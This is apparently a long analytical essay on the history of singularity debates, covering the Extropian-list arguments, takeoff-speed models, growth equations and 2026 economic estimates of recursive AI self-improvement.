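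The dispute became angrier in January 2002, when Hughes invited the Extropian list to comment on *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002), an essay about the list's politics. He traced belief in the singularity to a millenarian impulse found in many cultures, and called it a vision of "techno-Rapture" for alienated and relatively powerless technology enthusiasts. Yudkowsky replied within two hours that supporters gave specific technical arguments, which a critic had to address before attributing the belief to religious fervour. He argued that people had always wanted to fly and had told stories about winged angels, yet the Wright brothers still flew. He also objected that Hughes's source for the link, a 1997 paper by Bozeman, mentioned the singularity only in passing and gave no evidence.

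Yudkowsky was right about the logic, because a motive for believing something is not evidence against it. But Hughes had reason to see the resemblance, since Yudkowsky himself, in his 1998 comment, had given "Techno-Rapture" as another name for the final stage of the singularity.

By March Hughes had changed the passage. He now wrote that belief in the singularity was unique among millenarian movements because it was grounded in rational argument about measurable trends, and that its *popularity* also owed something to the appeal of apocalypse and redemption. This claim is more defensible because it could be true whether or not a singularity ever happens. In a later essay, whose abstract appears in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), Hughes argues that millennial habits of thought lead people to overestimate some catastrophic risks and underestimate others, and can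 make them fatalistic.

### Waiting, saving and spending

More's objection to "Passive Singularitarians" was to their conduct. He thought people were most at risk of passivity when they expected the singularity at a specific time, especially if they saw it as the inevitable result of other people's work. Sandberg had made a similar point in 1998, warning that people who regard the transition as destiny come to feel helpless about it.

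Hughes made the charge political. He thought the singularity appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it needed no collective action. Yudkowsky, who by then worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was indignant: "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" That is a good answer to Hughes, but it doesn't address More's complaint about the people who left the work to organisations like Yudkowsky's.

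Kurzweil disliked passivity as much as More did, but he also held that stopping technological progress was essentially impossible. More would not go that far, because the history of such arguments since the Enlightenment had made him wary of claims that anything was inevitable, especially by a particular date. He expected setbacks to be local and temporary, but still deadly for the people they affected, such as a patient with a nerve disease who might die before a cure arrived because religious conservatives had halted local stem-cell research.

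The date also mattered for financial planning. More told Kurzweil that which plans were rational depended on whether "the remaining human future" was 25 years or 50 years or more. A person could save heavily and let the returns compound, or spend almost everything until progress accelerated sharply. At a return of 5 per cent a year after inflation, a thousand dollars becomes about $3,400 in 25 years and about $11,500 in 50. Anyone who expects the world to be unrecognisable in 25 years has little reason to keep the money invested for 50.

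More did not discuss why saving too much is the less serious mistake. People who save and are then surprised by an early singularity have missed some holidays, but those who spend instead of saving will grow old without money if it comes late or never.

Many people on the Extropian email list expected a radical change soon. Hughes reports a poll of Extropians from February and March 2002 that asked when the next breakthrough or upheaval would "radically reshape the future of humanity". The average answer was 2017, and only 21 per cent expected no such event. More than half of those polled were under thirty, so they would be under forty-five in 2017. The question did not mention superhuman intelligence, and a poll of one email list is weak evidence about transhumanists in general. But it does suggest that the people More was worried about were not just a few eccentrics.

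### Could people understand superhuman minds?

Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking seriously past a certain point. He said that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Sandberg shared this worry, and Bostrom had objected that nobody can steer towards a good outcome without knowing something about it. These objections show that believing the claim does harm, but not that the claim is false, so several commentators attacked it directly.

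Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought about anything, not because minds form a single scale on which each is unable to understand those far above it. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between fairly general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and much more restricted ones. Human minds became general in this sense when humans acquired language. A general mind can follow almost anything if somebody explains it in enough detail, and groups of people already understand things that no single member does. He cited quantum computers, about which researchers had learned a great deal in a few years of serious work.

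Damien Sullivan, another commentator, made a similar argument from computer science. People seem able to act as universal Turing machines, meaning they can carry out, step by step, any computation that a computer can. If so, a superhuman mind would differ from ours in degree, roughly as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. A difference in kind would be like that between a computer and a wristwatch, and he thought belief in minds that surpass ours in this way was only a matter of faith. He admitted that if he were wrong, he might never know it.

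Both arguments prove less than they seem to. Unlike a Turing machine, people have limited time and memory. A computer with 4 kilobytes of memory cannot in practice run a program that needs 16 megabytes, and a person who would need ten thousand years to follow a superhuman proof will not follow it. Hanson's point about explanation also depends on the superhuman mind being willing to explain itself. Even then, people might understand its actions only afterwards, too late to plan for them.

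Finney asked only whether an insect's crude model of the world predicts human behavior in as much detail as the insect needs. It often does. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people who want to catch it, and lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with us. People might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts. This claim is modest and probably correct, but the example is less comforting than Finney made it sound, because a cockroach's model of a kitchen fails when somebody uses poison.

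The physicist Michael Nielsen thought that Vinge's singularity required three separate hypotheses:

- **Dominant AI:** within a few decades, AI will dominate every area in which human superiority used to matter.
- **Incomprehensibility:** if that happens, nobody can make predictions beyond that point.
- **Defeatism:** new technology will then make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to predict.

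He found the first highly questionable. Very intelligent beings may not want to run everything, or may be unable to. The physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Superhuman machines might also live alongside people without competing for the same resources, much as people live alongside bacteria.

Nielsen disputed the claim that a posthuman future would be incomprehensible, arguing that prediction requires only judging some futures more likely than others, not certainty. People could do this before the 1996 American presidential election, when Bill Clinton was the clear favourite over Bob Dole.

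Nielsen answered defeatism by arguing that people don't yet know what the laws of physics allow, but can find out. For example, in 1982 two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. No machine will build such a device, however intelligent it is. He gave a similar example from computing, a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which involves working out the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it. No ordinary computer can do this efficiently in every case. Nielsen conceded that limits of this kind were arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about politics or economic life after dominant AI arrived.

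Bostrom went further, predicting that a superintelligence would spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if there were several competing agents, economists could partly foresee their behavior. He also thought people could forecast the outcome from the values of whoever built the first superintelligence, because it would share those values and have the power to rearrange the world to suit them. This forecast holds only if, as Bostrom stated, the builders make no serious mistake in giving the machine its values. He also accepted a weaker version of the goldfish comparison, in which people might know what posthumans would aim for but have no idea what it would be like to live in their world.

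### What came of the discussion

In his message of 16 September, Vinge said that he had not written off Bostrom's upload scenario after all, which left Hanson without a definite position to argue against. Half an hour later, Hanson conceded that he had been wrong to assume Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold people's attention. He wrote that Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend his dramatic opinions about timing and speed. He compared Vinge to Drexler, who had written extensively on nanotechnology but, as far as Hanson knew, had never publicly defended his dramatic private opinions about its timing.

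Hanson failed to get the thesis tested, but he learned that its best-known supporter had no developed argument for speed. That doesn't make the thesis false, and Yudkowsky was working on an argument of his own. More's comment was more useful to later critics because he stated two assumptions about speed that people could attack or defend separately.

Some participants joked about the outcome. Mitchell Porter wrote on the list that he had found out what would really happen at the singularity by writing down the possibilities and flipping a coin. Yudkowsky posted a history of the debate in mock-biblical verse that ends with "And they are still debating." In it, every expert trusts his own field above all the others.

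The movement's official account of the singularity was more cautious than many of its members were. In July 1998, two months before the debate, Bostrom added a question about the singularity to the draft Transhumanist FAQ (Bostrom 1998, *FAQ*), which he and several dozen collaborators were writing for the World Transhumanist Association. The answer in the 2003 edition presents the singularity as something that "some thinkers conjecture", with a transformation that might take months, days or even hours. It treats unpredictability as a claim that is logically distinct from abruptness and needs its own argument. According to the same answer, transhumanists differed widely in how probable they thought Vinge's scenario, but almost all who expected a singularity expected it before 2100.

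## Would human-level machines quickly become superhuman?

People who expect human-level AI to quickly become superintelligent have offered two main arguments. Machines might speed themselves up until they outpace people, or they might redesign themselves to think better. The speed argument is simpler and easier to check.

### Doublings that sum to four years

Yudkowsky set out the speed argument in a 1996 essay, "Staring at the Singularity". He assumed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers of processors, and that human-level machines take over the design. Two years later their speed doubles. They now do two years' worth of thinking in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and the next three months:

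2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

An infinite series of doublings fits into four years. The tenth doubling, which makes the machines about a thousand times faster than at the start, comes a day and a half before the four years end.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers traced the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Chalmers noted that physics rules out infinite speed, but thought it unlikely that human brains were anywhere near the limit.

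The sum assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking and that only thinking takes time. If each doubling instead takes 50% more thinking than the last, the total rises from four years to eight. If each takes twice as much, every doubling takes two years and Moore's law merely continues at its old pace. If making and testing a new chip takes three months, however fast its designers think, doublings must come at least three months apart, and speed can grow at most sixteenfold a year. That is still very fast, but the machines would need years rather than hours to become vastly faster than people.

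Yudkowsky later marked the essay "obsolete" and, as Chalmers notes, stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends. By 1998 he was relying on software instead. He imagined a "seed AI", a program that understands its own code well enough to rewrite it and that need not start anywhere near human level. In his contribution to Hanson's 1998 discussion, he wrote that once self-improvement took off in software, the entire process could take a fraction of a second.

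### Three premises and a mouse

Chalmers tried to state Good's intelligence explosion precisely enough for opponents to say which step they rejected. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

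1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

All three hold only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of desire to build such machines, or deliberate prevention. The timescales are much longer than Vinge's. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, but someone could accept his whole argument and still expect going from human level to superintelligence to take forty years.

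Chalmers defends premise 2 by arguing that people will probably build AI by a method they can keep improving. Biological reproduction already makes human-level intelligence, but he points out that we can't produce geniuses by doing it better. Copying a brain neuron by neuron has the same problem, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. With programs that learn or evolve, however, engineers can usually improve the learning method or run it for longer.

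Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine builds a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the forty-ninth successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original. If instead each gain is half the previous one, so that 10 per cent is followed by 5 per cent and then 2.5 per cent, the machines keep improving but never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original.

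Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he still found proportionality plausible. He argued that even among humans, a fairly small difference in design ability can separate someone who designs a computer, such as Alan Turing, from someone who designs nothing important. This example is weaker than it looks, because Turing built on the work of earlier mathematicians, and one great invention does not show that the next will come as easily.

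Proportionality does not determine how fast machines would improve either. Forty-nine generations take 98 years if each lasts two years, and less than a year if each lasts a week. To conclude that superhuman machines would come "soon after", Chalmers added that the machines would run on hardware much faster than brains. How much this would shorten each generation again depends on how much of the work is thinking.

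Chalmers thought motives were the most likely thing to stop the process. People might decide not to build such machines, and a machine more intelligent than any person might see that creating a successor was not in its interests.

### Very fast insects

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow immediately. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to make anybody more intelligent. He saw no reason why a machine at the same level should do better.

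Max More accepted that people could speed up a human-level machine, giving it what Vinge called weak superhumanity. But he argued that a very fast human-like mind would still have a limited imagination, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and have to run experiments and wait for the results. And people can already get some of the benefit of speed by dividing a problem among many researchers. He expected millions of fast minds working together to bring "impressively swift improvements", but no sudden break. He thought large increases in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

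The comparison with cognitive scientists is fair but limited, because it covers only a few decades of work by a fairly small profession. A million machines, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, would do a hundred million years of thinking in one year. No human research community has come near that, so the scientists' failure is weak evidence about whether such an effort would succeed. More's point about experiments is stronger, because faster thinking does not shorten them.

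Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, doubted that better hardware would help much by itself. If people can model a small insect's intelligence now, he wrote, then a million times more memory and speed will give them only "a lot of very fast insects". Better minds would require better methods of design. Either humans, who work slowly, would have to invent these methods, or programs would have to evolve, which is also slow when every trial takes place in the real world. For example, nobody can quickly test thousands of random variations on the control software of a nuclear power plant.

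Chislenko was right about programs with a fixed design, but the distinction between speed and ability is less sharp than he thought. For systems that learn, more computing power during training improves their abilities as well as their speed, and a large share of recent AI progress has come from this. He may still be right about skills that machines can learn only through slow trials in the world.

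Hanson made the most general objection. He expected improvements in intelligence to get harder, because people usually make the easiest ones first. The intelligence explosion that many people pictured, as he described it, assumes that the task stays equally hard. A machine makes itself 1 per cent more intelligent and then does the same task a little faster. If the first improvement takes a month and each later one takes 1 per cent less time than the last, an infinite number of them fit into a little over eight years.

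Hanson offered several examples. Schools teach the most useful ideas first, so each further year eventually adds less to what a student can do, even though students also learn how to learn. Factory workers improve quickly at a new job and then more slowly. Average scores on intelligence tests rose greatly during the twentieth century, but the rise was steady and didn't accelerate. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law. As the engineers got better, he wrote, "their design tasks got harder."

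Moore's law is the best of these examples because it involves a feedback loop, in which engineers use computers to design better computers. The test scores are weaker evidence because people with higher scores were not redesigning human brains, so there was no strong loop that could have accelerated. In every example humans remained in charge of the work, so the examples don't show what would happen if the designer itself improved.

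### "Max More could be right"

Yudkowsky thought More's doubt was the best objection anybody had raised. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he argued that a machine with all the abilities of a human would exceed human level, because it would also have the abilities of a computer. He asked readers to imagine the chess champion Garry Kasparov joined to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and, a fraction of a second later, have the results of a million moves. A programming machine might also have a "codic cortex", which would perceive code as directly as the human visual system perceives shapes, whereas people must write code with a brain that evolved for other things.

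Yudkowsky described self-improvement with three quantities. Power is the amount of computing available, efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of it, and intelligence is the result. Power stays roughly fixed in the short run. A more intelligent program can make its own code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again. Suppose that each unit of added intelligence leads to improvements worth r further units. The total gain is then

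1 + r + r² + r³ + ... = 1/(1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. With r at 0.5 the original gain merely doubles, and with r at 0.9 it becomes ten times as large. With r at 1 or above there is no limit until something else changes. Yudkowsky called the place where a machine reaches that condition the "Transcend Point", and he called a stretch where improvements lead to almost nothing further a bottleneck. He gave no value for r.

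Yudkowsky expected the main bottleneck to come when a seed AI could improve its existing parts but did not understand its overall design. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, got stuck at about this stage because it could not program itself to work in new subjects. Once a seed AI got past that point, Yudkowsky thought, it would probably "go all the way".

He also strengthened More's case before answering it. He noted that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, and that this might mark a bottleneck for every kind of mind. He replied that people do not wire their own brains. Genes and embryonic development do that without any help from human intelligence, so the brain is not an example of a human-level mind trying and failing to improve itself. This weakens More's argument but does not show that a machine would succeed.

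The outcome also depended on how much computing power the first seed AI needed, which Yudkowsky admitted nobody knew. If a crude program required a hundred times the power of a human brain, then learning to run as efficiently as a brain would free 99 per cent of that power, and its intelligence could rise sharply. But if human programmers wrote an efficient program at the outset, it might have no spare power and stay near human level for years. He guessed that such a delay could last ten years at most, but didn't show how he got the figure. He expected a bottleneck below human level and then a "sharp snap upwards" that passed human level quickly. He called these ideas educated guesses and said several times that More could be right.

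Yudkowsky and Hanson took up the disagreement again in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. By then they were arguing mainly about whether a single machine or a small team could pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought not, because he saw capability as mostly a large collection of separate pieces of knowledge and skill. Thousands of people and firms find these pieces and then copy, sell and combine them, so a project with one good idea would still depend on the rest of the world for most of what it needed. He wanted forecasts to use concepts that economists had already tested on past growth.

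Yudkowsky replied that past growth was a poor guide because the human brain had stayed the same while everything around it improved. He also took the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a sign that a modest change in brain design can make an enormous difference in ability. In his post "Recursive Self-Improvement", he argued that once a system improves its own ability to make improvements, its progress will probably either stall or accelerate explosively. He thought a smooth soft takeoff was unlikely because it would require returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate.

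### When growth reaches infinity

A short equation shows what "the right rate" means. Let W be the stock of knowledge about how to build better machines, and suppose that it grows at a speed that depends on how large it already is:

dW/dt = W^p

The exponent p combines two effects. More knowledge makes better designers, which raises p, and the remaining problems get harder, which lowers it. If p is exactly 1, knowledge grows exponentially. If p is below 1, it keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. For p above 1, integrating the equation gives

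W^(1−p) = W₀^(1−p) − (p − 1)t

where W₀ is the starting stock. The right-hand side falls to zero, and W therefore becomes infinite, at

t = W₀^(1−p)/(p − 1)

The table uses W₀ = 1. One unit of time is how long knowledge would take to double if it grew linearly at its initial rate.

| p | W after 1 unit | W after 5 units | W after 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
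| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 2 | infinite | | |

Both the 1996 speed argument and Hanson's imaginary engineer correspond to p = 2. The designers' speed is proportional to W, and each unit of their work adds a constant percentage to W, so W grows at a rate proportional to W². If the 1996 machines could use each small gain at once instead of waiting for the next doubling, W would reach infinity in about 2.9 years rather than four.

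Growth that becomes infinite in a finite time can still take a long time to get there. If knowledge starts out growing by 10 per cent a year, one unit of time in the table is ten years. Growth with p = 2 then becomes infinite after ten years, but growth with p = 1.1 takes a century. In practice a physical limit would stop the growth before then. The equation also assumes that p never changes, which seems unlikely in any real research programme.

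The table also counts against Yudkowsky's claim that a smooth takeoff is unlikely. Steady exponential growth requires p to equal exactly 1. But after one unit of time, knowledge has grown by a factor of 2.6, 2.7 or 2.9 for the three middle values of p, and few real measurements would be precise enough to distinguish these. Even with p at 0.9, knowledge grows a thousandfold in ten units. A fairly wide range of returns could therefore produce growth that looked like a soft takeoff for a long time.

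### Kurzweil, Moravec and the double exponential

In his 2002 conversation with More, Kurzweil described an earlier exchange with Moravec about this same equation, although neither wrote it in terms of p. Kurzweil used V for the computing that a dollar buys and W for knowledge about how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Leaving out the constants, V = W and dW/dt = V. This is the case p = 1, which gives ordinary exponential growth.

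Moravec objected in an email of February 1999 that this was too pessimistic, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. A better sorting method might halve the work a program has to do, a better chip layout might double the computing from the same number of circuits, and a better manufacturing process might double the number of circuits in a given space. Together the three give eight times as much computing. He therefore proposed V = exp(W). The equation becomes dW/dt = exp(W), and its solution is

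W = log(−1/t) and V = −1/t

Here t is negative and increases to zero, at which point both quantities become infinite. Moravec then conceded that new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so inventions do not all multiply. The two men agreed that V = exp(W) was too optimistic and V = W too pessimistic.

Kurzweil and Moravec looked for the weakest assumption under which knowledge would become infinite in a finite time. Kurzweil noted that if spending on computers also rises in proportion to knowledge (W), total computing power (V) is W². He added a constant of 1 so that growth could start from zero knowledge, which gave dW/dt = W² + 1. The solution, W = tan(t), becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57. Moravec placed the boundary for this somewhere between V = W and V = W². He found that region hard to analyse and supposed that growth just short of infinite would be too fast to compute.

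The boundary is easier to locate than he thought. If V equals W raised to any fixed power above 1, W becomes infinite in a finite time. This is true even for a power of 1.01, although it takes a hundred units of time if W starts at 1. V = W log W is even closer to V = W. In that case log W grows exponentially, so W is the exponential of an exponential. W then grows extremely fast, but it never becomes infinite and is easy to compute.

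Kurzweil believed that the real trend was a double exponential of this kind. He got there by adding outside spending, N, which grows at its own exponential rate, to his original model with V = W. But the formula that More and Kurzweil printed is wrong. With its constants tidied up, it reads

V = Ca · (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t)

Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so this equals Ca · Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), an exponential in t squared. Its percentage growth rate rises by the same amount every year, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential grows exponentially.

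Kurzweil's assumptions do support what he claimed. If spending is N = e^(nt) and c is a constant, then

dW/dt = c·e^(nt)·W

Dividing by W and integrating gives

W = W₀ · exp[(c/n)(e^(nt) − 1)]

This is a true double exponential, so the mistake in the printed algebra doesn't change the conclusion. The conclusion still depends on spending that keeps growing exponentially, whatever happens in the rest of the economy.

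Kurzweil rightly concluded that the difference between a surge and a wall "results from a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". He was struck by how easily the formulas could produce infinity. That is also a reason to distrust them, since both men chose equations that seemed plausible and had no measurements to distinguish p = 0.9 from p = 1.1. More replied that some technologies, such as programming languages and tools, seemed to improve slowly and would hold back the faster ones. He admitted that he could not model this.

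### What the recent estimates suggest

AI systems now do a substantial amount of AI research, so economists have begun to look for the missing numbers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. They ask by what percentage the speed of further improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent, a number that plays the role of p. If it is below 1, growth tends to fade unless people keep adding researchers and chips. If it is above 1, AI progress accelerates even when the number of researchers and chips stays the same, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

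Past evidence favours Hanson. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors the number was well below 1, so steady progress required ever more researchers. Studies of software suggest the same if only humans do the research. AI adds another loop, because better algorithms make better models, and those models then help to find better algorithms. To judge whether the extra loop is strong enough, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

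- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so they set this at 1.
- **The response of ability to efficiency.** When efficiency rises 2.7 times, models gain about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.
- **The response of research to ability.** This is how much more research gets done for each extra point on the index, and it is the quantity that nobody has measured well.

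The product reaches 1 if each point adds about 15 per cent to research productivity. At that level, the loop barely sustains itself. Making algorithms 2.7 times better adds 6.5 points, which raises research effort about 2.7 times, and that effort eventually makes the algorithms another 2.7 times better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

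Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading that gain over the 16 points gives the estimate of 9 per cent a point. With this figure, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the loop does not yet sustain itself. The engineers would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold.

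The calculation is rough, and changing one number can reverse the answer. The fourfold figure is the engineers' own opinion and probably too high. Technical workers in a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would halve the product to about 0.28. But Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every kind of improvement. If research effort still grew only threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the product about 1.2, above the threshold. So the evidence leans against a self-sustaining loop at present but doesn't rule one out.

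The loop also appears to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models from 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

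A shortage of computing power might stop the loop even if the machines became excellent researchers, which is a modern form of More's point about waiting for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and 10 per cent to the final training of models. If clever researchers can learn the same things from fewer experiments, faster thinking will keep speeding up research. But if every discovery needs a fixed amount of computing, research can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues put that growth at about 3.3 times a year, close to the growth in research effort they already assume. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure which possibility is closer to the truth, but their results were inconclusive and the question remains open.

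An acceleration could also start and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They consider a model whose training has two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part accounts for half the cost, making one almost free only halves the total. They also think it plausible that machines will improve rapidly at narrow skills, such as optimising code, where a computer can quickly check the answer, but much less at messier work. Chalmers had earlier asked whether a skill that improves itself, such as programming, would improve other abilities too. If it didn't, machines could become superhuman AI researchers without becoming superintelligent.

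Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the strength of the self-improvement loop from its speed. He defines R as the boost that each improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. As with r in Yudkowsky's scheme, gains grow from one round to the next only if R is above 1. But each new model must be trained, tested and released before it can help build the next one. However much research the machines do in the meantime, a gain can multiply by at most R per cycle. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a gain can multiply by at most 2.25 in a year. A hard takeoff lasting hours or days would require a far larger R or a cycle of hours. Such a short cycle may be possible for a program that edits its own code, but not for one that needs months of training.

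Rising difficulty can also stop a runaway before it reaches superintelligence. Burtsev illustrates this with hypothetical numbers, in which ability runs from 0 today to a limit of 1, with human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Research gets harder at a rate of 2/(1 − x), where x is the level of ability. If the boost from AI stayed constant at 5, R would start at 2.5 and fall to 1 at x = 0.6. Machines would still be accelerating their own progress when they passed human level, but that acceleration would end well before superintelligence, leaving ordinary progress to cover the rest. A major new idea could move the limit and restart the runaway.

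Burtsev also shows that improvements that spread between laboratories can sustain a loop that no laboratory could sustain alone. Suppose each of two firms has an R of 0.6 from its own improvements and gains another 0.5 from the other's. Neither exceeds 1 alone, but together they reach 1.1. The takeoff would then look more like the one Hanson described in 2008, in which many groups advance together by using each other's discoveries, than like Yudkowsky's, in which a single machine outpaces everyone else.

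## Would superhuman intelligence transform the world quickly?

Even if a superintelligence already existed, it would still have to change factories, hospitals and governments, and anyone who expects this within weeks needs to explain how. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, More found such a rapid transformation of the world even less plausible than the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence. He wrote that the idea of an overnight transformation "comes more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist".

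### Money, helpers and waiting

More hoped to become a superintelligence one day, but he did not think he could then change the world alone. He would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and he would have to run experiments and get things built. He allowed that purely intellectual work might advance quickly. For everything else, he thought a superintelligence would mostly have to work at the pace of the slower organisations around it, and would speed up the whole economy only slightly. He therefore expected a surge even if superintelligence appeared suddenly.

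A superintelligence might design a promising anti-ageing drug in an afternoon, but somebody would then have to manufacture it, persuade a regulator to allow trials and recruit volunteers. Learning whether it makes seventy-year-olds live longer would mean waiting while the volunteers get older. Simulations might replace some of the waiting, but they would need data from real bodies first.

Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of problem, Amdahl's law. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and s the factor by which thinking speeds up. The whole project then speeds up by

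1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If thinking became a thousand times faster, a ten-year project that is half thinking would still take about five years. It would take about a year if thinking made up 90 per cent of the project, and about forty days at 99 per cent. The speedup therefore depends largely on how much of the work is not thinking, and on whether a cleverer planner can reduce that part too.

*There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) describes the same problem on a much shorter timescale. Sandberg writes that the world is "sluggish and hard to coordinate for fast controllers". For example, a processor running at three billion cycles a second has to wait at least 20 cycles for a signal to reach a robot arm a metre away and return. If the arm takes half a second to move, the processor waits 1.5 billion cycles. Sandberg adds that speed can have abrupt effects when it passes a threshold.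 By his account, computers became fast enough in 2006 to drive cars in natural surroundings. But companies were still introducing driverless taxis one city at a time in the 2020s.

Benford, a physicist and novelist, told Hanson in 1998 that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that such a term always exists. In the earlier growth equation dW/dt = W², knowledge (W) becomes infinite in a finite time. If we subtract a small drag of 0.01W³, W levels off at 100. If the drag is a million times weaker, W levels off at a hundred million. Drag therefore keeps knowledge finite, but growth could still be fast and large.

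In More's view, the pace would depend strongly on how many superintelligences were at work and how far they outperformed people. He thought one or a few would not accelerate the economy much, and even a greatly advanced one would matter little beside billions of people with enhanced minds working in well-connected companies. If superintelligence came from a closer union of people and machines, which he considered most likely, it could spread quickly and speed up the change.

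The effect depends on how many machines there are and how much work each does. A hundred thousand machines that each do the work of ten people add the equivalent of a million workers, which is tiny next to a world workforce of more than three billion. Ten million machines that each do the work of a thousand people add the equivalent of ten billion. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel (2011) thought the number of machines would depend on hardware. If the first suitable AI needed a world-class supercomputer, a massive effort might produce hundreds of such machines within a couple of years, but probably not a million. If it ran on ordinary computers, people could copy it much faster.

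More's claim about a lone superintelligence is weaker than his claim about experiments. He treated the superintelligence as a very able participant in the economy that must raise money and win allies like anybody else. A mind far enough beyond ours might be very good at both, and it might invent a way to avoid the slow steps. He was right that it would need help at first, but we can't infer from this how long it would need help.

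### A larger economy or a faster-growing one

Hanson accepted that smarter or faster minds would make the world richer, but he disputed that they would also make it grow faster. If calculations take less time, some kinds of production become cheaper and world output jumps once. That jump by itself gives no reason to expect faster growth afterwards.

The table compares three imaginary economies, each with an output of 100 before any change. The second gets 50 per cent more output from AI all at once and then returns to normal growth. The third gets no jump, but its growth rate doubles.

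| Years later | 3% growth throughout | One-time gain of 50%, then 3% growth | 6% growth throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| 10 | 134 | 202 | 179 |
| 14 | 151 | 227 | 226 |
| 50 | 438 | 658 | 1,842 |

A sudden 50 per cent gain in output would astonish the people who lived through it, but it would only bring forward about 14 years of ordinary growth. The economy would remain exactly one and a half times as large as it would have been without the gain.

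The argument works best for machines that produce goods and services. If they speed up research instead, discoveries come faster, and growth rises until the remaining discoveries become hard enough to cancel the gain. Hanson also acknowledged that growth rates might rise with the size of the world economy, so that a one-time gain could lead to faster growth. But he pointed out that this process would already have been operating for millennia, so it would continue the historical acceleration rather than exceed it.

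Hanson made a larger exception for copying minds. Human workers take about two decades to raise and train, whereas an uploaded mind could be duplicated as soon as a suitable computer was available. He expected spurts of growth from removing this limit and from making the easiest improvements to uploads. If machines could build and run their own replacements, the workforce could double as quickly as factories could make the computers. This might make growth faster for good, which a faster processor doesn't necessarily do.

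### How far ahead could one group get?

In his 1998 comment, Sandberg asked whether new technology spreads faster than it advances. If it does, most people keep up reasonably well. Otherwise, the leaders move further ahead, and a small group might transform itself while everyone else stays much the same.

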